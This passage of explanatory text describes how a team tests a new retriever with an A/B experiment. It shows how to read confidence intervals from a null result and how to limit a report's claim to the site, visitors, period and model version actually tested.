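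The team writes down its predicted effect, then runs an A/B test on the outcome it chose at the start. It also tracks things that could get worse, such as delay and complaints. If the test finds no significant difference, the team needs to report a confidence interval. An interval from a 0.2-point fall in rephrasing to a 0.2-point rise rules out the 1-point improvement the team hoped for, while an interval from a 3-point fall to a 3-point rise means the test was too small to settle the question.

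A report on the live experiment should state the scope of its claim. If the share of visitors who rephrase falls from 20% to 19%, with a 95% interval for the fall of 0.3 to 1.7 points, the team can report that the new retriever reduced rephrasing on its site, among the visitors it tested, during that month. It can add that the offline tests suggest better evidence is the reason. It should also name the languages, devices and model version, and say that it didn't measure whether visitors made better decisions. Another team could then see which of those conditions its own site shares and which it would have to test again.
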